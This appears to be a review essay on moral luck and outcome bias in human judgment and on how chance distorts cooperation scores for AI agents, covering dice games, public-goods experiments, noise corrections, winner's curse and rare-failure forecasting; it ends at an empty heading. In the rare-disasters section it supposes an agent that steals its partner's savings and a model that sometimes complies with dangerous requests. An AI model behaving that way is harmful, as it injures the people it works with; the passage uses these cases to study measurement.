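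In a further experiment, Cushman changed the stories in which the partner had escaped injury, so that the partner let go in time but then picked up another piece of hot metal and got burned. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner and failed, participants blamed and punished her less if this second accident happened than if nobody got hurt, although her intentions were the same. They rated her action only slightly less wrong. Cushman explains this with the same two mental processes as in children. He argues that the second burn makes people look for whoever caused it, and they clear Jenny because she didn't.

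### Punishing an unlucky roll

Cushman and colleagues' 2009 three-dice game put money at stake, unlike the judgments of Jenny. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll: selfish, fair or generous. Each die had a two in three chance of producing the split it was named for and a one in six chance of each of the others. For all nine combinations of die and result, 30 people in the other role stated how much they would add to or take from the first player's earnings, up to $9 and at no cost to themselves.

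Eleven of them responded only to the result, and 14 responded to both the result and the die. Nobody responded to the die alone, and the other five added $9 every time. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. A player who chose the fair die and got everything therefore received a lower average response than one who chose the selfish die and split the money equally.

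Some of this may be an attempt to even out the money. To measure this, the researchers ran a version with a single die, so the first player had no choice. A selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17, about half of the original effect. The other half appeared only when the first player had some control over the split. Confusion about the odds is an unlikely explanation, because 28 of the 30 people could explain which die they expected the other player to choose by referring to its most probable result.

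### Punishing a partner or leaving

Martin and Cushman's 2015 two-dice game added the option of changing partners. In it, 31 Responders could adjust the Roller's earnings, and another 31 could keep the same Roller for a second round or switch to a new one. Each Responder decided in advance what to do for every combination of die and result. Some responded to both the die and the result, so the columns below can add up to more than 31.

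| Responders who reacted to | Adjusting earnings | Staying or switching |
|---|---|---|
| The die chosen | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| The result | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Neither | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

When Responders could adjust earnings, the die and the result each changed their response by about 61 cents. When they could leave, the die had a large effect, but the result's effect was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

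The evidence that the two groups differed in their sensitivity to results is weaker. Of the 12 people who ignored both die and result when adjusting earnings, nine gave the Roller the full $2 every time, since it cost them nothing. When people who ignored both factors are excluded, 74% of those adjusting earnings reacted to the result, compared with 29% of those deciding whether to leave. With everyone included, the figures are 45% and 26%, a gap that could be chance. The difference was reliable in both analyses only after Martin and Cushman added the answers of 54 Rollers who had imagined themselves as Responders. A dislike of unequal earnings could also explain the difference, because a Responder can even out earnings by adding or taking money but not by switching partners. The two-dice experiment had no version without a choice of die, so it can't show how much of the 61 cents came from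 this dislike.

Liddell and Kruschke (2014), in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, measured the inequality directly. Each student played with four automated players. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game randomly raised or lowered each contribution by 2 to 4 points, within the limits of 0 and 10, then multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. Everyone saw both the intended and the actual contributions. The student could then fine other players, paying a quarter of a point for every point deducted.

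In the first experiment, with 160 students, fines depended more on a player's actual contribution than on the intended one. The second, with 351 students, also let them exclude a player at no cost, and a new player took the empty place. Fines still depended more on actual contributions, but exclusion depended more on intended ones. Both patterns remained after the researchers allowed for how many more points the player had earned than the student judging them. Actual contributions also had some influence on exclusion.

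A third experiment, with 258 students, tested whether they were really fining carelessness. A player who knows that chance may remove 4 points can guard against this by contributing more. This experiment instead left half of all contributions unchanged and replaced each of the others with a random number from 0 to 10, so players could not prevent a low contribution by being careful. Students still gave actual contributions about as much weight in their fines as before. When deciding whom to exclude, they relied more on actual contributions than before, perhaps because a player's intention had no effect on the result once a random number replaced it.

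Students also followed the group's example when deciding whom to exclude. They gave actual contributions more weight when the automated players punished by actual contributions than when the automated players punished by intended ones. Fines stayed much the same in both cases. If people's choice of partners is this easy to influence, their preference for well-meaning partners may be a default that can change.

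In all of these games, the person responding sees what the other player chose but not why. Only 18% of Rollers picked the fair die when Responders could adjust the Rollers' earnings, compared with 52% when Responders could leave. Martin and Cushman suggest that people may dislike rejection more than an unlikely $2 penalty, or that a small financial incentive may have weakened their wish to be kind. If the first explanation is right, some Rollers picked the fair die to avoid rejection. A Responder who stayed with one of them rewarded the right choice but may have misjudged the motive, and fear of rejection wouldn't keep that Roller generous in a last round.

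### Outcome bias

One explanation for these results is that people who punish bad luck are making a mistake. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles, and their outcomes, to students. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the choice had been reasonable. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent when things had gone well. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, this time showing different outcomes to different people, and found the same bias.

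If outcome bias is a mistake, people should correct it when they notice it. Kneer and Machery tested this in *No luck for moral luck*. In their main story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son beside a filling bathtub for five minutes while answering the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one study, 196 people read about only one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read about both, so they could notice and correct any outcome bias. The table gives the effect of the outcome as the difference between the two mothers' average ratings, in standard deviations.

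| Judgment | Effect among people who read one story | Effect among people who read both | Share of those who read both and rated the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Comparing the two stories reduced every effect, and the effect on permissibility wasn't statistically reliable in either study. When the researchers asked another group directly whether the two mothers were equally blameworthy, 87% agreed, but only 52% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. Some people may have rated the mothers the same to look consistent after seeing both stories. Still, the results cast doubt on some philosophers' assumption that most people find an unlucky agent more blameworthy. They also conflict with part of Cushman's account, because blame followed the same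 pattern as wrongness here and only punishment differed.

A third study, with 566 people who each read one story, helps explain the bias. Those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, while those who read about the safe child put it at 47%. They didn't think Anna had known more about the danger than Beth, but they were more inclined to say that she should have known. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Learning that something happened makes it seem to have been more likely all along, so the person who risked it seems more negligent.

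Hindsight can't explain the punishment of unlucky Rollers, though, because the players had the exact odds in writing. Responders also had to choose a response to every combination of die and result, so they were comparing lucky and unlucky Rollers. Even so, 14 of 31 Responders in the two-dice game and 25 of 30 in the three-dice game let the result affect how much they gave or took. A wish to even out earnings explains some of this, but only about half of the effect of a selfish result in the three-dice game. Some people apparently still punish bad luck even when they know the odds and can compare the alternatives.

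### Punishment as teaching

Martin and Cushman doubt that a general bias explains this, because such a bias should distort people's choice of partners as much as their punishments. They propose that people evolved or learned to punish bad results because doing so changes how others behave. Someone who harms you by accident may not realise it, and punishing them teaches them to be more careful. Deciding whether to leave a partner only requires predicting how they will behave, so the last roll should matter less.

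Two results from the three-dice game fit this idea. People punished a selfish result more when the other player had some control over the split and could therefore act differently another time. They did not reward a generous result more when the player had control, perhaps because there was nothing to correct. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing results also protects against people who lie about their intentions.

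But Baron and Hershey's students were also more willing to let a decision maker choose for them after a good outcome. That is closer to choosing a partner than to punishing one, so outcome bias isn't confined to punishment. One possible reason for the difference is that people can take a good medical result as a sign of skill, but not a good dice roll.

A bigger difficulty, as Martin and Cushman admit, is that punishing an unlucky Roller who picked the fair die teaches nothing useful. The game was also anonymous, and the adjustment came after a single round. Martin and Cushman reply that the urge to punish is a rule of thumb that developed where people met repeatedly and could learn from punishment, and that it misfires in the laboratory. A rule of thumb saves people the effort of working out whether each punishment will do any good. It is also harder to exploit, because someone who punished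 only when it worked would stop punishing anyone who stubbornly ignored it.

This reply is plausible, but it makes the teaching explanation hard to test, because punishment that couldn't teach anything is counted as a misfire rather than as evidence against it. A pilot version of the two-dice game offers a better test, because Responders who could adjust earnings played a second round with the same Roller. Teaching should have been most worthwhile there, but almost all of them neither punished nor rewarded. They said afterwards that they feared the Roller would retaliate. This doesn't refute a theory about how the urge to punish evolved, but it suggests that teaching the Roller wasn't a strong motive in itself.

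Liddell and Kruschke tested whether people take the usefulness of punishment into account. Two of the automated players in their third experiment started by contributing about 8 points, then raised their contribution by 2 after a round in which they were fined and lowered it by 2 otherwise. The other two kept contributing about 3 points regardless of fines. Students were less likely to exclude players who responded to fines than equally low contributors who didn't. In one typical case the difference was about 25 percentage points. Students were also about 17 percentage points more likely to fine the responsive player in that case, but they fined the responsive player more in only about half of all the cases the researchers compared. So people noticed when fines weren't working, and they reacted mainly by excluding the player. A rule of thumb that ignores whether punishment works would explain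 the fines better than the exclusions.

The two explanations differ on why people are sensitive to results, but under both, punishing an unlucky fair-die Roller is an error. The Responder has either misjudged the Roller because of a bias or tried to teach someone who has nothing to learn. Neither explanation gives a developer who can see which action an AI agent selected a reason to penalise it for an unlucky result.

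### Judging machines

People might apply different standards to an AI agent than to a person. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of scenarios in which either a human or a machine did the same thing. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the people for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Separate groups of 150 to 200 people read that the attempt to save everyone failed, that it succeeded, or that the decision maker chose to save half.

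When the attempt failed, participants judged the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's, though equally intentional. When the decision maker saved half of the town, participants judged the algorithm and the politician about equally. The results were similar for a forest fire or a hurricane instead of a tsunami.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, but the successful rescue doesn't fit this neatly. Although both the politician and the algorithm saved everyone, people rated the politician's decision as more moral and more intentional. If they judged the algorithm only by its results, it should have earned as much credit. They also judged the algorithm less favorably than the politician when the outcome was unlucky.

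The main evidence for the general claim is a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong an action seems (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) the same person thought it was, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

The model also accounts for some people judging everything more harshly than others. Its last term lets harm add more to judged wrongness when an action seems intentional. B₁ is about 0.35 for machines and 0.2 for humans, and B₃ is between 0.30 and 0.35 for machines and above 0.5 for humans. If an action seems completely unintentional, going from no harm to the greatest harm therefore adds about 0.35 to its judged wrongness for a machine but only 0.2 for a human. If the action seems fully intentional, the increase is roughly 0.7 for both.

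These figures support the claim that people excuse accidents less readily when a machine causes them. They don't support the stronger claim, made in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. In the same model, making the most harmful kind of action seem fully intentional instead of unintentional raises its wrongness by between 0.14 and 0.20 for a machine and by between 0.35 and 0.40 for a human. Intention therefore appears to matter about half as much for machines as for humans.

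Even this weaker conclusion is tentative. Hidalgo and colleagues call one of their assumptions "heroic", because learning that the agent is a machine also changes how harmful and intentional its action seems. Perceived harm also differs from the realized outcome, since participants considered the same failed rescue more harmful when an algorithm had attempted it. Judgments varied by scenario too, with people harsher on machines in accidents that injured someone but harsher on humans in cases of unfair hiring or admissions.

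The difference may also depend on how people see the machine. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo experimentally changed how participants saw machines, and found that they judged machines more as they judged humans when they thought the machines had more agency, meaning the ability to plan and act. If that is right, people may pay more attention to the intentions of AI agents as the agents become more capable.

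Some researchers already treat the difference as settled. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which individuals help others according to their reputations. In the model, a human who refuses to help can keep a good reputation if the other person had a bad one, but an artificial agent's reputation depends only on whether it helped. They cite the earlier experiments for this difference. Their own study had no human participants, so it can show what would follow if people judged machines this way but adds no evidence that they do.

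Liddell and Kruschke's students came closer to judging machines, since every player they fined or excluded was a program. But the researchers told them only that the other players might be automated, and didn't record what each student believed. A more direct test would be to repeat the two-dice game and tell some Responders that their Roller was an AI agent. They would see both the die and the roll, so the experiment could show whether they gave the roll more weight than Responders paired with a person did.

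## How much credit outcome scores misattribute

Responders who punish an unlucky Roller at least know which die the Roller picked. People who score AI agents by outcomes often don't record the equivalent choice, so they credit agents for some results that were due to chance. How much credit they misattribute depends on the number of observations and the kind of luck involved.

### Two Rollers, several rolls

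Suppose one Roller always picks the fair die, which gives an even split 2/3 of the time, and another always picks the selfish die, which gives one 1/3 of the time. A tester ranks them by how often they split the money evenly. After one roll each, the selfish Roller ranks higher 1/9 of the time, when the fair die gives a selfish split and the selfish die gives an even one (1/3 × 1/3). The Rollers tie 4/9 of the time, when both splits are even (2/3 × 1/3) or both are selfish (1/3 × 2/3). The ranking is right only in the remaining 4/9 of cases.

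| Rolls each | Fair-die Roller ahead | Tied | Selfish-die Roller ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 5 | 79% | 14% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The first few extra rolls mostly break ties, and going from one roll to three barely lowers the chance of a reversed ranking. A tester who records which die each Roller uses gets the order right after a single round. Martin and Cushman ran only one or two rounds, which was enough to study how people react to Rollers but far too few to rank the Rollers by results.

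### Correcting for noise

Execution noise distorts cooperation rates in a similar way. Let *p* be the share of moves in which an agent intends to cooperate, and *e* the chance that any move flips. An executed move is cooperative if the agent intended to cooperate and the move didn't flip, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*), or if the agent intended to defect and the move flipped, which has probability (1 − *p*)*e*. Together these give:

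observed rate = e + (1 − 2e)p

If noise flips one move in eight, an agent that always means to cooperate appears to cooperate 87.5% of the time. One that means to cooperate 90% of the time appears to do so 80% of the time, and one that always means to defect gets credit for cooperating 12.5% of the time. Noise at this rate pulls every score towards 50% and shrinks the gap between any two agents by a quarter.

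A tester who knows *e* can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

This correction estimates how often the agent meant to cooperate, but it doesn't identify which defections were accidents. When *e* is 1/8, it magnifies sampling error by a third and can produce impossible results, such as an estimate of 110% for an agent whose executed moves happened to be 95% cooperative. If half of all moves flip, the executed moves contain no information about intentions, so no correction is possible.

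To find how many moves it takes to tell two agents apart, we can adapt a formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use for comparing coding agents. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two rates, each agent needs about this many moves:

n = z² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

Here *z* depends on how sure the tester wants to be. Setting it to 1.645 gives the more cooperative agent roughly a 95% chance of scoring higher. For the agents that mean to cooperate 100% and 90% of the time, the formula gives 130 executed moves per agent, or 25 per agent if the tester can record intended actions.

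These figures are approximate because the formula treats the scores as normally distributed and ignores ties. With 25 intended actions each, the exact chance that the less cooperative agent has chosen to defect at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, and reaching 95% takes 29. With 130 executed moves each, the chance of ranking the two agents correctly is about 94%, and reaching 95% takes about 143. A common, stricter research standard requires an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, which raises *z* to 2.80 and the approximate requirements to 376 executed moves or 71 intended ones.

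By any of these standards, the test has to be about five times longer with noise. The smaller gap between the agents accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the extra randomness in their moves accounts for a factor of 3. But if noise affects all agents equally and each move independently, outcome scores will still rank the agents correctly given a large enough sample.

### Variation between runs

The calculation counts independent moves, but moves within a repeated game usually depend on each other. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures variation between whole runs of a game instead of between rounds. If the correlation between moves in the same ten-round game, called the intraclass correlation, were 0.5, it would take 130 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 715 moves, or about 72 games, to learn as much as from 130 independent moves. *Stochasticity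 in Agentic Evaluations* uses the same statistic to measure how consistent agents are when they repeat a task.

Scores for whole runs can also differ greatly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on workplace software, describes a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first and 0.70 in its third. Someone who ran each model once could have concluded that either was far better than the other.

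Bjarnason and colleagues found similar inconsistency across a whole benchmark. In one set-up, the coding agent DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. At the typical variation they observed, detecting a two-percentage-point difference between agents takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

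An agent that is unpredictable on every task can have the same average score as one that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate consistency score. For an agent that succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts at a task, the score is (2*s* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If this score were applied to cooperation, an agent that decides by coin flip in every game would score 0, and one that always cooperates in half of the games and never in the others would score 1, although both cooperate 50% of the time.

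These studies measured success at tasks, but behaviour in some cooperation games is much steadier. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the three larger models settled into cooperation with no variation across ten runs. Ten identical runs are still weak evidence that a model will always behave that way, because a model that broke the pattern in a quarter of its runs would have about a 6% chance of following it ten times in a row.

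### Where more data doesn't help

Noise that affects agents unequally can make the less cooperative one score higher. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* estimated error rates of 7% for one model and 21% for another. Suppose that these errors were pure execution noise, that the first agent meant to cooperate 90% of the time, and that the second always meant to. The first would appear to cooperate 84% of the time and the second only 79%. A larger sample would make the tester more confident in the wrong order. Correcting both scores with the same average error rate wouldn't change which is higher, so the tester has to measure each agent's error rate separately.

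Co-players can have an even larger effect on a score. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put language models in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining savings. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 120 units in every game, almost always by contributing 2 units each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six copies, the groups reached 120 units in only 11 of 30 games.

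Groups usually failed because a player did not contribute in the last round. When the group needed one more round of equal contributions to reach the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of cases and Gemini in 0.1%. If a tester scored Gemini by group success, its score would fall from 100% to 37% because of its partner. Playing 3,000 games instead of 30 would make the 37% estimate more precise but would not remove the partner's effect.

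Scoring individual payoffs would be worse. All six players share the same pool and risk of catastrophe, so whoever contributes less than the others can expect to keep more, unless missing the target makes catastrophe certain. Huynh and colleagues point out that group success can also hide waste. Copies of Grok 4.20 reached the target as reliably as copies of Gemini, but kept contributing long afterward. Their expected payoff averaged 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini.

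One remedy is to give every agent the same co-players. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues did this in a contest with entries from 25 teams, reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). Their scoring method depends on the share of agents in a scenario that cooperate, so it credits an agent partly for what others do. To separate its contribution, they tested each entry both as a "resident", with its copies in the majority, and as a "visitor" among agents that followed a different strategy. All entries ran on the same language model, so differences in their scores came from the teams' own code or from chance. These controls make comparisons between entries fairer, but a visitor's score still partly reflects how the agents around it behaved.

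The wording of a test can cause the same kind of error. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2 with the same strategic persona written in two formats. When two copies played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with one format and 23% with the other. Against four simple programmed opponents, changing the format changed the cooperation rate by only 27 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect was smaller against a copy than against the programs. Because the size of the error depends on both the model and its opponent, a tester can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

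Errors also accumulate when agents respond to each other's moves. Suppose two agents play tit for tat and each move has a one-in-eight chance of flipping. Each copies the other's last executed move, so the chance of cooperation in round *t* is ½ + ½(0.75)^t. That is 87.5% in the first round but 53% by the tenth. They cooperate on average 64% of the time over ten rounds and about 51% over a hundred, so a longer game makes the same two agents look less cooperative. The noise correction doesn't solve this, because most of the later defections are intended retaliation.

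### The luck of the winner

Picking the highest scorer adds another bias, because the top agent is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose twenty agents each intend to cooperate 90% of the time. If one move in eight flips, each should score 80%. After 130 moves each, the highest score will average about 86%, close to the 87.5% expected of an agent that always intends to cooperate.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, on language model leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. On a coding benchmark with 173 entries and 500 tasks, two leaders tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The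 benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Eleven other entries were too close to the leaders to separate from them reliably.

More data reduces this bias, but slowly. Under the assumptions Xu and colleagues use, a tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the bias. Adding contestants of similar ability increases it. If the tester needs an unbiased score only for the winner, it takes less work to test the winner again on new games and ignore its winning score.

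### Rare disasters

Scores from ordinary samples also overrate agents that fail rarely but badly. If *n* independent rounds contain no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean test of 1,000 rounds therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 disasters in a million rounds of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that typical tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

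Measuring average harm has the same problem. For the agent that steals its partner's savings in one round out of a thousand, a test of 1,000 random rounds gives the right average loss only if it includes exactly one theft, which happens 37% of the time. The test is just as likely to include no thefts, which makes the estimated loss zero. In the remaining 26% of cases, it includes two or more, and the estimate is at least twice the true loss.

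Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each query. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a small chance of complying. They measure or estimate that chance for many queries, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones users will send, so it can't predict a theft that only becomes possible in a situation the tests didn't include.

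In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure by working up to it through less severe ones. They find the prompts that produce the worst behaviour in an initial sample, search nearby for prompts that produce still worse behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. If each of three steps has a probability of one in ten, the final event has a probability of one in a thousand. They applied this method to responses that ran far too long or repeated themselves, using prompts generated from a mathematical distribution. The resulting probabilities allow comparisons between models but don't estimate how often real users would see such failures. Applying the method to cooperation would require a scale of severity, and a betrayal that wasn't preceded by milder failures would be hard to reach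 in steps.

### Sharing credit within a group

Even without noise, a group's result doesn't determine how much credit each member deserves. Suppose a project succeeds if at least two of three agents contribute, and all three do. Without any one of them, the other two would still have succeeded. If credit means the difference an agent made, given what the others did, nobody gets any. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fishermen escape individual blame for a similar reason. If only two agents contribute, each gets full credit by the same definition, and the total credit is twice the value of the success.

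The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. It is calculated by adding the contributors one at a time, crediting whoever changes the outcome, and averaging that credit over every possible order. Three agents can join in six orders. The project always succeeds once the second agent joins, and each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If only two agents contribute, they get half each and the third gets nothing.

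*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the Shapley value the standard starting point for dividing credit, but argues that the division should also reflect how the agents' work is organised. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the Shapley value to set payments between self-interested language-model agents, so that each agent gains by helping the group. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using it to decide which agents to reward during training.

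The calculation requires the outcome that every possible subgroup would have achieved. A team of ten agents has 1,023 subgroups, not counting the empty one, and if the agents behave randomly, a tester has to run each subgroup several times or test only a sample of them. The result still depends on luck. An agent's share rises from a third to a half if another agent fails to contribute, and an agent whose contribution failed because of a tool error gets nothing.

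Judging the choice before the result is known gives a different answer. Suppose each attempt to contribute has a one in eight chance of failing. If two agents try, both attempts must work, and the project succeeds 77% of the time. If the third also tries, the chance rises to 96%. When all three attempts work, the project would have succeeded without the third agent, but its decision to try had still raised the chance of success by 19 percentage points.

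### Taking luck out of a score

When the odds of a chance event are known, a tester can subtract its effect directly:

adjusted score = result − (value after the chance event − average value before it)

With the fair die, the Responder gets $1.33 on average. An even split pays $2, or 67 cents more than average through good luck, and a selfish split pays nothing, or $1.33 less through bad luck. Correcting for luck gives $1.33 in both cases, so one roll is enough to measure the choice.

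The value of a poker hand is harder to calculate, but an estimate is enough. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that subtracts the estimated effect of each deal from a player's result. These adjustments average zero over all possible deals, even if the estimates are poor, so the average result stays correct. Better estimates remove more luck. The method reduced the number of hands needed to reach a conclusion by more than a factor of ten. Without such a correction, even a heavy loss by the program Claudico to professionals over 80,000 hands was only on the edge of statistical significance.

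AIVAT also adjusts for an agent's own random choices if the tester knows its policy. Suppose a Roller picks the fair die 80% of the time. Removing only the luck of the roll gives a score of $1.33 for picking the fair die and $0.67 for picking the selfish one, so the score measures the intended action. Removing the luck of the choice as well gives $1.20 every time, so the score measures the policy.

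The difference can decide whether an agent seems to have won. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, recall that the poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in an experiment against human professionals, but AIVAT showed it was playing better than them. Kim and Sandholm also abused the method deliberately, fitting its value estimates to the results of 10,000 hands. This made all 14 players appear to be winning by enormous margins, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. A tester therefore has to set the estimates before seeing the results.

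This kind of adjustment works well in cooperation tests where the tester adds the noise and knows its exact rate. Huynh and colleagues do something similar by scoring expected payoffs instead of randomly deciding whether the catastrophe happens. But testers can't adjust for tool failures and unfamiliar co-players in the same way, because their odds are unknown. The adjusted score also still measures payoff. Adjusting for luck would have measured GPT-4o's low score in CoopEval more precisely, but it would not have given GPT-4o any credit for the cooperation that other models exploited.

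## What happens to cooperation when agents respond to intentions

A player who misjudges another may retaliate, and the mistake then affects what both do next, whereas a tester's mistake affects only the agent's score. We can therefore also compare outcomes, intentions and policies by how much cooperation survives when agents judge each other on each basis.

### Why tit for tat breaks down

The earlier example of two tit-for-tat players, who drifted towards cooperating only half the time when one move in eight flipped, holds for any amount of execution noise. Let *x* be the chance that one player's executed move is cooperative, and *e* again the chance that a move flips. The partner means to copy that move, so the partner's next executed move is cooperative with probability

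e + (1 − 2e)x

This equals *x* only when *x* is ½. From any other starting point, the chance of cooperation moves towards ½, and its distance from ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2*e* each round. If only one move in a hundred flips, halving that distance takes about 34 rounds, but the chance of cooperation still approaches 50%.

The trouble comes from the players' policy rather than from misreading the record, since every retaliation in such a game answers a defection that really happened. Win-stay-lose-shift uses the same record and does much better. In the response table in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017), a player with this policy cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. After one accidental defection, both players therefore defect once and then cooperate again. Two such players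 cooperate about 97% of the time if one move in a hundred flips, and about 71% of the time if one in eight does.

Two tit-for-tat players who copied each other's intended moves would do better still. They would always intend to cooperate, so if one move in eight flipped, 87.5% of their executed moves would be cooperative.

A player who can't see her partner's intentions usually knows her own, and that can be enough to restore cooperation after a mistake. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, propose that a player who notices her own error should start doing the opposite of her partner's last move. Suppose Mia defects by accident while Leo cooperates. In the next round both defect, because Leo copies her and she does the opposite of what he did. Then Mia cooperates while Leo copies her second defection, and in the round after that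 both cooperate. Mia returns to ordinary tit for tat once both are cooperating. She also returns to it if Leo alone defects twice in a row, which limits how long he can exploit her. Forgiving every defection would be riskier. Yi, Baek and Choi point out that a population of tit-for-tat players can drift into unconditional cooperation, which eventually invites defectors.

### When players can see intentions

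Rand and colleagues tested whether people use information about intentions to avoid such feuds. In their noisy prisoner's dilemma, each pair continued after every round with probability 7/8, so games averaged about eight rounds. A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in the low-return games or 8 in the high-return games. The researchers compared players who could see each other's intended moves with players who saw only executed moves and players in a game without errors. The comparison covers 338 people, 210 of whom had taken part in an earlier study by the same team. The table shows how often players cooperated in the last four games of a session.

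| Condition | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |

When players could see intentions, cooperation returned to about the level of the games without errors, or higher. Game theory predicts that this can happen. If both players in a low-return game cooperate until one of them intends to defect, and then defect for good, each expects to earn 7 points in an average game. A player who defects from the start against such a partner expects only 3.25, so cooperating is the better choice. If players can see only executed moves, an accident can set off the same punishment, and errors flip at least one of the two moves in 23% of rounds. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player gains by abandoning alone. In the low-return game with hidden intentions, the only equilibrium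 is for both players to defect every time.

Rand and colleagues estimated which mixture of strategies best explained people's moves. Strategies that ignored outcomes made up 77% of the mixture at low returns and 69% at high returns. These totals include always cooperating and always defecting, which ignore intentions too. Strategies based on intentions alone made up a little over half of the mixture in each case. The clearer evidence is that when a partner's intended and executed moves differed, the player's next choice matched the intended move 82% of the time. In the one-shot three-dice game, by contrast, nobody responded to the die alone.

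Players also used simpler strategies when they could see each other's intentions. Only 43% of the cooperative strategies relied on no more than the last round when intentions were hidden, compared with 74% to 81% when they were visible. Rand and colleagues suggest that when intentions were hidden, people used the longer history to work out what their partners meant to do.

Two minorities still paid attention to outcomes, in opposite ways. At low returns, about 15% were "punitive" and retaliated after two rounds in a row in which their partner either intended to defect or defected by accident. At high returns, about 19% were "tolerant" and retaliated only if their partner both intended to defect and actually defected.

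The tolerant players may have wanted to show that they were willing to cooperate, since they had a lot to gain from it. The punitive players may have disliked earning less than their partners, or feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect retaliation and keep defecting. The evidence for tolerance is weaker. When returns were high, players cooperated 36% of the time after a failed attempt to defect and 28% after a successful one, a difference that could be chance. Neither habit reliably reduced players' earnings, which may be why they showed no sign of unlearning either one. If anything, more players took outcomes into account in later games.

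How people think about noise may also matter. Rand and colleagues described the same chance process to 96 people online, either as an error that changed a player's move or as a lottery attached to it. Readers of the error version rated a resulting defection as less intentional, at 2.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the lottery version. This could explain part of the contrast with the dice games, where a player chooses a gamble and nothing overrides the choice.

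### When players can only announce their intentions

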